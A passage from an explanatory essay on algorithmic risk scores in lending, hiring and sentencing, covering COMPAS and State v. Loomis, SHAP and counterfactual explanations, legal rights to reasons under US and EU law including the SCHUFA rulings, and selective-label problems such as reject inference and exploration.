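Sources disagree even about how many inputs COMPAS uses. Rudin and colleagues first described it as based on 137 variables, and later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* gives the number as "six inputs only". The company may be counting each scale as one input, however many answers go into it.

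For a defendant, the weights can matter more than the number of inputs. Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole and only afterwards noticed an error on his COMPAS form. He could point to the wrong answer but could not show that it had changed his score. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic, but the people it scores do not. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the defendant in *State v. Loomis* could not examine how much his answers had counted.

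### When two explanations disagree

A company with a complex model can still give reasons for a score by using a post-hoc explanation, a calculation that divides the finished score among its inputs. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a widely used example. It adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members.

Omar, a hypothetical applicant, has a missed payment, a debt in collection and newly opened accounts. A typical applicant has none of these and has a 10% risk of default. The lender's new model adds 18 percentage points if someone has a missed payment or a debt in collection, and nothing more for having both. New accounts add 6 points. Omar's risk is therefore 34%, and the lender refuses anyone at 30% or above.

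SHAP explains the 24-point gap between Omar and the typical applicant by adding his three inputs one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. The missed payment adds 18 points in the three orders where it comes before the debt and nothing in the other three, so it averages 9. The debt also averages 9, and the new accounts add 6 every time.

Another method starts with Omar's actual inputs and changes one to its typical value. Removing the missed payment leaves his risk at 34%, because the debt alone is enough to add the 18 points.

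| Input | SHAP value | Fall in risk if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 9 points | 0 points |
| Debt in collection | 9 points | 0 points |
| New accounts | 6 points | 6 points |

Both columns are correct. SHAP divides up the difference between two people, while the second method predicts the effect of one change. If the lender gave Omar the inputs with the two largest SHAP values as its reasons, he might pay off the debt and find his risk still at 34%. Waiting for his accounts to age would lower it to 28% and get him the loan, although account age ranks last by SHAP value.

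SHAP values also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If Omar were compared with an applicant who has missed a payment but is otherwise typical, his missed payment and debt would both get 0 points and his new accounts would get 6. An explanation should therefore state its method and its comparison. The explanation describes only how the model behaves, so it can't show that a missed payment causes default or that the lender is right to count it.

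### Models that people can read

Rudin and her colleagues would rather replace opaque models than explain them. As an example of a readable model, they give a rule that a program derived from arrest data. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using the rule, but a reader can see at once that it counts a 20-year-old man with no record as a future offender, and can object to that.

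A readable score also helps judges. A judge who knows how much a defendant's age contributed to the score can consider other facts, such as a place on a drug treatment programme, without counting age twice. Short forms are also less likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong at random, about 23% of forms with 26 answers will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

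Explanations of complex models can be accurate without being readable. In the stroke experiment, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. The formulas matched the models' predictions closely, but half had 128 terms or more.

In the same experiment, Liu and Yang found that logistic regression, the method behind the lender's two-line formula, predicted death within six months as well as three other models did. This result counts against the usual objection that readable models predict less well. Liu and Yang compared the models by their C statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Logistic regression scored 0.794, and gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a more flexible additive model scored between 0.789 and 0.794.

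Rudin and colleagues cite several studies that found the same for reoffending, including in the Broward County data. equivant disputes one comparison, in which a rule with two inputs matched COMPAS, saying the researchers had probably developed and tested the rule on the same sample. That would make the rule look more accurate than it is, though a rule with only two inputs is unlikely to overfit a large sample by much.

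Fuster and colleagues' random forest for mortgages is an exception to this result. An organisation that wants a complex model can build a readable one from the same data and report the difference in accuracy on new cases. It can then weigh any gain in accuracy against the drawback of refusing people for reasons nobody can follow.

### The case for secrecy

Companies and public bodies argue that people who know a formula will game it. For example, if Dana's parents added her to an old credit card and the average age of her accounts rose from two years to seven, her estimated risk under the lender's formula would fall from 38% to 22%. She would get the loan without having become any more reliable. But publishing the formula would do some good if she learned from it that missed payments count heavily and stopped missing them.

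The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for inputs that people can change without changing their behaviour, such as answers to a questionnaire, and weakest for age and past convictions. Hiding the weights also doesn't stop people from manipulating an input that everyone knows about. Teachers in Washington, for example, knew that higher test scores would help them without having to see the value-added equation.

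Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to keep a formula hidden. A rival could copy the lender's formula using the same three test cases that revealed it, and Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can work out features of commercial AI models from their outputs alone. Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting intellectual property encourages companies to invest in research, and that COMPAS took years of work. But they argue that courts don't need to rely on this incentive, because academics already build equally accurate tools at no cost to the justice system. This argument is weaker for a private lender, whose profits may depend on predicting default better than its competitors do.

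A lender can protect its formula from competitors and still let an independent auditor run many test cases under a confidentiality agreement. A court can also buy a tool that its maker has patented, since a patent requires publication. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was trying to make its own model public through a patent.

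## Using legal rights to obtain reasons for a score

A refused borrower who can't run test cases through a lender's model may still be able to demand an explanation. Laws in the United States and Europe give some people a right to reasons, to a copy of the data behind a decision and to the correction of mistakes. What arrives depends on the type of decision and on whom the person asks:

| Decision | Whom to ask | What should arrive |
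|---|---|---|
| An American lender refuses a loan | The lender | The main reasons, usually no more than four |
| An American lender relies on a credit bureau's report | The bureau | A free copy of the file and an investigation of any disputed entry |
| An American employer plans to reject someone over a background report | The employer | A copy of the report before the rejection is final |
| A Wisconsin judge considers a COMPAS score | The court | The score and a written warning about its limits, but not the weights |
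| A European company relies heavily on an automated score | The firm that produced the score | An explanation of how the firm used the person's data, and a chance to contest the result |

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives an American lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let the lender just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score.

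Dana may still learn little from the letter. According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and a lender may name a factor without explaining how it counted against her. Dana's letter could read "missed payments; length of credit history". The lender would not have to disclose its 30% threshold or either weight, so she could not tell that she would have got the loan without the missed payment.

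Lenders also have some choice over which reasons to give. Under the commentary, they may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. As Omar's case showed, the factors that rank highest in such a comparison may not be the ones an applicant needs to change to get the loan.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not withhold specific reasons because their model was too complicated to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that ticking the nearest item on the standard form was not enough if that item did not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped could not just write "purchasing history".

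Both circulars appear not to have been among the 67 guidance documents the Bureau withdrew in May 2025. They do not bind courts, but the duty they describe comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### Correcting the data behind a score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people access to the files that credit bureaus and background-check companies keep on them. Anyone can dispute an entry for free. The company must normally investigate within 30 days, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.

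This right can change a decision even if the person being scored does not know the formula. If Dana's missed payment belonged to somebody with a similar name, deleting it would bring her estimated risk under the lender's threshold.

The Act exempts risk scores and other "predictors" from the general duty to disclose a file, but separate provisions cover credit scores. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit score must tell that person the score and the main factors that lowered it.

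An employer needs an applicant's written permission to obtain a consumer report, the Act's term for a report that a company assembles about someone for use in decisions such as lending or hiring. The employer must also give her a copy before rejecting her because of it, so she has time to point out a mistake.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether these rules apply to hiring scores. Job applicants filed the class action in California in January 2026, alleging that Eightfold's software gathers information from sources such as social media profiles and scores how likely each applicant is to suit a job (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, and that it never told them about its reports or let them dispute the contents. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data from candidates and its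 customers.

The dispute over data sources matters because a company that assembles outside information about people looks much more like a credit bureau than one that supplies software for sorting an employer's own applications. The applicants also lost some official support in 2025, when the CFPB withdrew a 2024 circular that treated some hiring scores as consumer reports.

The applicants do not have to show that the scores discriminate. If they win, people in their position should get notice, a copy of the report and a way to correct it, but not necessarily the formula. An applicant could then find out that Eightfold had the wrong employment dates for her without learning how many points the mistake had taken off her score.

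### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The COMPAS tool rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that the use of the rating denied him due process, because the tool's maker would not reveal how COMPAS weighed his answers.

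In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that his COMPAS score came from public records and his own answers, so he could check and dispute that information. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

The court ruled that judges may consider such a score when deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community under supervision, but not as the deciding factor. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. These uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who concludes that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison.

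The court also required any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge that the maker keeps the weights secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as too risky. But a judge who reads this warning still can't tell whether a particular score is too high, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

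The judge who sentenced Loomis had given reasons besides the risk score, which probably helps explain why the court asked for less than the federal judge in the Houston teachers' case a year later. Even so, a defendant facing prison got less access to the calculation than the Houston judge thought a teacher might need.

### What European courts have required

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but people can then usually demand a human review and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

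Companies could escape these duties by splitting the work. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculated scores but left the decisions to banks, which did not know how it had calculated the scores. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in its first SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that both the bureau and the company using the score must therefore rely on a legal exception and provide safeguards.

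The second ruling settled what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court decided (C-203/22) that she was entitled to know which of her data the firm had used and how, in terms she could understand. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. One acceptable approach would be to show how far different data would have changed the result. Omar learned from this calculation that he should wait for his accounts to age. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

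Both rights depend on how heavily the company relied on the score, which an outsider rarely knows. SCHUFA says its score is only an aid to decisions and points out that banks also consider income and occupation. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four claims against SCHUFA back to a court in Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that claimants can demand fuller details if a company's decision depended decisively on the score. Austria's administrative court applies a similar test in a ruling published by gesetzefinden.at (2026).

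Applicants may therefore need evidence about a bank's internal process before they can find out how the bureau scored them. A sensible first step is to ask the bank in writing whether anyone reviewed the application and what would have happened with a higher score.

### SCHUFA's published points

On March 17, 2026, SCHUFA launched a score that people can calculate themselves. According to Huertas, it uses 12 criteria, while the old method used about 250 pieces of data. Each criterion earns a fixed number of points, and the total ranges from 100 to 999. People can see their data and score in a free account.

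Lena and Karl are invented people who have always paid on time. Lena is 24. She moved to a new city eight months ago and opened a current account there, four years after her first one. She has never had a credit card or a loan. Karl is 58, has lived in the same house for more than 20 years and is still paying off the mortgage. He has had the same bank for over 20 years and the same credit card for over 15. The points used to score them come from SCHUFA's pages on the criteria and, for three of the loan criteria, from the consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026).

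| Criterion | Possible points | Lena | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 23 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 24 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 6 | 94 |
| Age of newest revolving loan | 0–36 | 36 | 36 |
| New accounts and cards, or inquiries about them, in the past year | 0–117 | 82 | 117 |
| Inquiries by shops, phone companies and others in the past year | 0–99 | 99 | 99 |
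| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 | 61 |
| Instalment loan history | 0–19 | 9 | 9 |
| Mortgage or mortgage guarantee | 0–55 | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | **708** | **989** |

Lena is one point short of the second-highest band, which runs from 709 to 775 according to Expatica, a guide for people living abroad. The table shows that her new account will stop lowering her score by 35 points when it turns a year old in four months, which will take her to at least 743. Getting a credit card now would lower her score, because her 24 points for not having one would drop to zero for six months and the application could take off another 38.

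The table also shows that if she had stayed in a family home where she had lived for 20 years, she would have 796 points and be in the top band, which starts at 776.

A settled default would have lowered her score far more than any of this, by 164 points at first and by 112 after two years. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score for someone with an unpaid default, and only tells the company that the default exists.

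However, Lena can't be sure that a lender will see her 708 points. SCHUFA reported that only about a quarter of the companies that had bought its older industry scores were using the new one, including 8 of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use it by the end of 2026. The others have until the end of 2028, partly because banks need their regulator's approval to switch. Christine Steffen, a consumer adviser whom Jäger quotes, objects that people can't tell which score a company is using in the meantime. Few people may even check their score, since a survey reported in *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) found that most Germans had never looked theirs up.

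### Knowing a weight and having it justified

Lena knows that she got 6 of a possible 94 points because she moved recently, but she doesn't know why length of residence should matter that much. On its page about the criterion, SCHUFA writes only that people who moved recently have a statistically higher risk of payment difficulties, and it gives no default rates.

Even if the statistics are right, they may not justify the weight given to time at an address. Suppose 4% of people under 30 default and 1% of people over 50 do, regardless of how long they have lived at their address. If 80% of recent movers are under 30 and the rest are over 50, 3.4% of recent movers will default. If only 10% of long-term residents are under 30 and the rest are over 50, 1.3% of them will default. Recent movers would default more than twice as often, although moving had no effect on anyone's risk. Time at an address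 would be a proxy for age, which SCHUFA says it does not use.

To rule this out, SCHUFA could publish default rates by length of residence among people who match in age and on the other 11 criteria. The same test would help with the mortgage criterion. SCHUFA says people with mortgages default less because banks check them thoroughly and lend mainly to people with stable finances. That is plausible, but it means Karl earns 55 points partly for having been well off enough to buy a house.

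Many complaints about the new score are more about whether its criteria are justified than about whether they are secret. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected cases from its members' advice centres between March and May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). One man had more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts, but scored only 695 points. Savings are not among the 12 criteria. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks. Others lost points after switching banks to avoid fees, and one man asked what his flat had to do with his finances.

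Some people also had trouble using their rights. One reported that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. Another asked specific questions about his score and received a general explanation. The federation selected striking cases and warns that they can't show how common such problems are.

SCHUFA's own figures are more favourable. It says that 83% of people stayed in the same band after the change, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. It also told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score in the top two bands. This shows that most young people can score well, but it doesn't show whether those who score badly are riskier.

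Since November 20, 2026, a new section of German data protection law, § 37a, has limited which data certain scores may use. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, sex, name, bank account movements and address data among the excluded inputs. If "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address, SCHUFA would have to drop a criterion worth up to 94 points. The age of a credit card is not on that list, though young people also tend to have newer cards.

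§ 37a BDSG applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities. For other scores, companies should take the section's lists into account when they weigh their own interests against those of the people they score. Whether the section applies directly therefore also depends on how strongly a bank relied on the score.

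### Duties that start in 2027

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more than explanations. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, grade pupils or help decide who gets public benefits, among other uses. The makers of these systems will have to examine training data for bias, document how the system works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties come closer than a right to see the weights does to requiring a justification, but most of the documentation will go to regulators and customers, not to the people scored.

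Organisations that use such a system will have to tell people so. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help applicants who can't show that a score was decisive, because the article also covers decisions made partly by a person.

The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including a ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. A simple table of points like SCHUFA's may fall outside the Act if it does not meet the definition of an AI system.

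Colorado has delayed its law too, and weakened it. The 2024 version would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess the systems' impact. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care, among others. Companies must tell people when they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the tool played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A Coloradan whom an employer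 rejects in 2027 will be able to learn that a score counted against her, but the law will not require the employer to show that the score predicts who does the job well.

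## Accounting for people whose outcomes are never recorded

People can use their legal rights to correct what an organisation has recorded about them, but not to obtain a record of something that never happened. Lenders and employers have no outcomes for the people they turned away. Courts have the same problem, known as selective labels, because they never see whether a defendant they jailed before trial would have turned up for the hearing.

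Medicine has the same problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the disease only in the patients they chose to examine further.

### How far the missing outcomes could move the result

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600 (5%) default. The lender's records don't show whether the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, so the default rate for all 1,000 could have been anywhere from 3%, if all 400 would have repaid, to 43%, if none would have.

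The range can be wider in real data. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit and recorded 169 defaults. By the same arithmetic, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%.

Only assumptions or new data can narrow such a range. If the invented lender assumes that the people it refused are at least as risky as those it accepted, the bottom of the range rises from 3% to 5%. If it also assumes that they are at most four times as risky, the top falls from 43% to 11%. The first assumption is reasonable for any score that works better than chance, but the second is a guess. Readers of a vendor's accuracy figures should ask how many people the test left out, then recalculate the figures twice, assuming first that all of those people had the predicted outcome and then that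 none did.

### Why retraining leaves wrong refusals in place

Suppose the lender's data include ten seasonal workers, four of whom defaulted, and ten taxi drivers, one of whom did. The model estimates the risk at 40% for seasonal workers and 10% for taxi drivers, but the true rates are 15% for seasonal workers and 40% for taxi drivers. In a sample of ten, the chance of an error at least this large in the same direction is about one in twenty for each group.

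The next year, 100 people from each group apply, and the lender keeps its 30% threshold. It lends to the taxi drivers, and about 40 of them default. The retrained model raises their estimated risk to 37%, so the lender stops lending to them. It refuses all the seasonal workers, so it gets no new data on them, and their estimated risk stays at 40% however many loans it makes to other people. At the seasonal workers' true risk, each $1,000 loan would have earned $150 on average, so the lender gives up about $15,000 a year that its accounts don't show.

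*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model. A lender that keeps approving only applicants above its current cut-off can end up with a cut-off that is too high, and so accept too few people from minority groups.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

Credit scorers usually address this with reject inference, in which they assign an outcome to each refused applicant and then train the model on all applicants. The result depends heavily on how they assign those outcomes. The table applies three common methods to the 400 people the lender refused, and assumes that a model built on accepted borrowers estimates their average risk at 35%.

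| Method | What it assumes | Defaults among the 400 | Default rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every refused applicant as a default | The lender made no wrong refusals | 400 | 43% |
| Use the risks from the model built on accepted borrowers | Refused and accepted people with the same data default equally often | 140 | 17% |
| Raise those risks by half ("parcelling") | Refused people default 1.5 times as often as accepted people with the same score | 210 | 24% |

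Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) note in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* that the second assumption is common, even though the two populations may differ. It fails if a loan officer turned people down because of a court judgment missing from the model's data. It also fails if the lender has never accepted anyone of a certain kind, because the model has no similar borrowers to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this lack of similar cases is likely wherever human decision-makers all agree about a type of case.

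A more ambitious correction uses a variable that predicts default but does not directly affect the lender's decisions. If accepted and refused applicants who are alike on everything else differ on this variable, that must be because the two groups differ in how many would default. In principle, the lender can use the difference in the variable to infer the missing outcomes.

In 2013 Bücker and his co-authors tried this on the German bank's data, using the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address. When Bücker returned to the analysis, he found that time at the address hardly predicted default, scoring 0.33 on a test of predictive strength for which the usual minimum is 10. None of the bank's 13 inputs met both conditions, and neither did any of the six he checked in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American lender. This is to be expected, because lenders try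 to base their decisions on whatever predicts default.

Few lenders can check how well reject inference works, because they don't know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, is an exception because it approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of those borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the normal way, so an estimate of applicants' risk based only on accepted borrowers would have been far too low.

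Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods against the random sample and concluded that reject inference could improve a score only modestly. Guessed outcomes were more useful for evaluating a score than for training one. Their evaluation procedure gives each refused applicant a random outcome, with a probability taken from an earlier score, then measures the new score's performance and averages it over many repetitions. They estimated that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% by using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept. The method still relies on the earlier score being roughly right about the refused applicants.

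### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with the New York City judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. Cases reach these judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average, but lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would jail. The study uses this difference as a kind of natural experiment. The main recorded outcome was failure to appear in court, which the study counts as a crime.

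Suppose Judge Adams releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss a court date. Judge Brown, who has 100 similar defendants, releases 80, and 14 of them miss one. An algorithm then ranks the 90 people Adams released by risk, and seven of the ten it ranks riskiest are among those who missed a date. If the court had jailed those ten too, 80 people would have remained free and 11 of them would have missed a date, three fewer than under Brown. This comparison uses only recorded outcomes, because Adams released everyone the algorithm ranked.

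The method can't show how the ten people whom even Adams jailed would have behaved. It also tests the algorithm only as an addition to a lenient judge's decisions, since Adams had already removed those ten from the pool.

The study's best-known figures come from a policy simulation in which predicted risk decides who is released. This rule cut simulated crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

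Some of the people released in that simulation had actually been jailed, so their behaviour had to be estimated from released defendants with similar records. The estimate may be wrong if judges noticed something that the records omit. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60, and 12 of them (20%) miss a court date. If the other 40 are just as reliable, releasing them would add 8 missed dates. If the judge jailed them because they had said they would flee, and half would have done so, releasing them would add 20.

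*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information leads to misleading evaluations. When judges know more than the algorithm does, the data may support only a range of results, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out such ranges for certain error measures. The evidence that the algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did is therefore firmer in the comparison between judges than in the headline figures. Neither shows what judges would do if given the algorithm's scores.

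### Accepting some people in order to learn

A lender can get real outcomes by approving a few of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants approves 20 of the 400 it would refuse, chosen at random, and 10 of them default. The lender loses $4,000 on these 20 loans, compared with a profit of $150,000 on the 600 normal loans. Ten defaults in 20 loans suggest a default rate of roughly 30% to 70% among refused applicants. This narrows the possible default rate for all 1,000 applicants from 3–43% to about 15–31%.

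In experiments with three real-world datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. They also found that approving some of these applicants improved the quality of the rejections, but that overall accuracy was highest when none were approved. A lender that judged the experiment by overall accuracy would therefore probably cancel it.

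*Adaptive Bounded Exploration* proposes limiting how often the lender explores and how far below its cut-off it goes. A $1,000 loan at 35% risk loses $50 on average, so 20 of them would cost the invented lender $1,000 instead of $4,000. But if the lender stopped at 38% risk, it would learn nothing about the seasonal workers, whose estimated risk is 40%.

Another approach is to favour the people about whom least is known. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method ranks candidates by the most optimistic estimate reasonably consistent with the data. Four defaults among ten seasonal workers are compatible with a true risk as low as 17%, which is under the lender's threshold, so it would approve the next 100 who apply. If 15 of them defaulted, the lender would have 19 defaults in 110 loans and could keep lending with some confidence, but if 40 defaulted, the optimistic estimate would rise above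 the threshold and the lending would stop.

### A résumé screener that explores

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) applied the UCB method to 88,666 applications that a large American company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

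The economists built two models to choose whom to interview. Both used the results of past interviews to predict whether an applicant would be hired, and updated as new results came in. The conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, which favoured applicants with unusual education, work history or demographics.

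| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share of those chosen who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Compared with the recruiters, the conventional model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model's hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the conventional model's, but both were far higher than the recruiters'.

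The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who got no interview would have done. To deal with this, Li and colleagues first looked only at people who had been interviewed, and found that those with high model scores were much more likely to be hired. They then gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those not interviewed, which produced the figures in the table. This second method assumes that recruiters had no important information that was missing from the data. That assumption is easier to accept here than in a bail court, because the recruiters never met the applicants.

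The third check used the same idea as the bail study. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones, so the strict recruiters did not seem to be spotting hidden talent. Among applicants whose interview depended on which recruiter they got, those the exploring model rated highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

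The company never used either model to choose interviewees, and the models could learn only from people its recruiters had interviewed. "Hired" is also a target proxy for doing the job well, and interviewers may have their own biases. The company had performance ratings for only a few of the people it hired, and these weakly supported the models' choices.

The main models also used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which could expose an American employer to a discrimination claim. A version of the exploring model without those inputs still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. Compared with the version that included them, it selected more Asian and fewer White applicants.

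### Thin credit files

Exploration can't help much if an applicant's file contains almost no information about her. Suppose that in each of two groups, 40% of applicants have a 10% risk of default and 60% have a 50% risk. Everyone in group A has a long credit history that shows which kind of borrower they are, so the lender approves 40 in every 100. In group B, 50 in every 100 have equally informative files, and the lender approves 20 of them. The other 50 have thin files, with few loans or few years of history. The model can do no better than give each of them the average risk of 34%, so the lender refuses them all.

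Group A's approval rate is 40% and group B's is 20%, although the two groups are equally risky. The score is calibrated for people with thin files, since 34% of them would default. But the lender turned away 20 people who were as reliable as those it approved from group A. If the average risk had been 25%, it would have approved everyone with a thin file, including the risky ones. Poor information therefore hurts a group when its average member is too risky to meet the lender's threshold.

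Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem with credit records for 50 million Americans. They used two methods to estimate how risky refused mortgage applicants were. One was to look at how those applicants had repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among people with mortgages, defaults on other loans were closely correlated with mortgage defaults. This method leaves out applicants who had no other loan.

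The second method is like the comparison between judges, but it compares the same banks at different times. Regulators periodically examine how well American banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra borrowers show how well applicants close to the cut-off repay their loans.

VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% to 9% worse at ranking minority and low-income applicants by risk than at ranking others. In an economic model of the mortgage market, the random error in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

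Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and tried machine learning with hundreds of inputs, but the gap in accuracy between groups hardly changed. Differences in what the credit files contained, such as the number and variety of past loans, explained about half of the gap. Some of the rest seems to reflect defaults that are harder to predict from any past data, for example because a person's income depends more on the state of the economy.

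The economists estimated that making the score equally precise for every group would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been wrongly refused. The estimate measures the benefit of better information but doesn't show how to get it. Adding payday loans to the files, for instance, did not explain the remaining gap.

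Refusals help keep some applicants' credit files thin. Someone who can't get a first loan has no repayments for the next lender to see, so unequal lending now leaves lenders with unequal information later. A loan made to learn about an applicant teaches the lender something, and it can also break this pattern for her if she repays it.

### Who pays for the experiment

A borrower who doesn't repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused her. About 1,300 of the 1,967 people Monedo approved at random fell at least three months behind, and some of them would not normally have got a loan.

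*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a model of lending in which a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. In the basic version, the score of an applicant who is refused doesn't change. If repaying adds 40 points and defaulting subtracts 100, a borrower with a 20% risk of default gains 12 points on average, while one with a 50% risk loses 30. With these numbers, lending to anyone whose risk is above about 29% lowers their score on average.

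That calculation leaves out the good a loan may do the borrower and the harm of being refused. In the first example, being refused a loan sent Dana to a payday lender and damaged her record. But the calculation suggests that a lender should start with applicants near its cut-off, and should not treat the $4,000 it lost on 20 random loans as the whole cost of the experiment.

The lender can take on more of that cost itself. It could decide not to report missed payments on these loans to credit bureaus, or write off part of the debt when a borrower struggles to repay. It could also lend $200 at first instead of $1,000, though repaying a small loan may not show that someone can manage a larger one. At the least, it could tell applicants that it would normally refuse them the loan, so they can decide whether to take the risk.

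Exploration is easier to defend in hiring, at least at the interview stage. After an unsuccessful interview, the candidate has lost some preparation time and is disappointed, and the company has lost a few hours of its staff's time. Nine in ten interviews at the company in *Hiring as Exploration* already went to people it did not hire.

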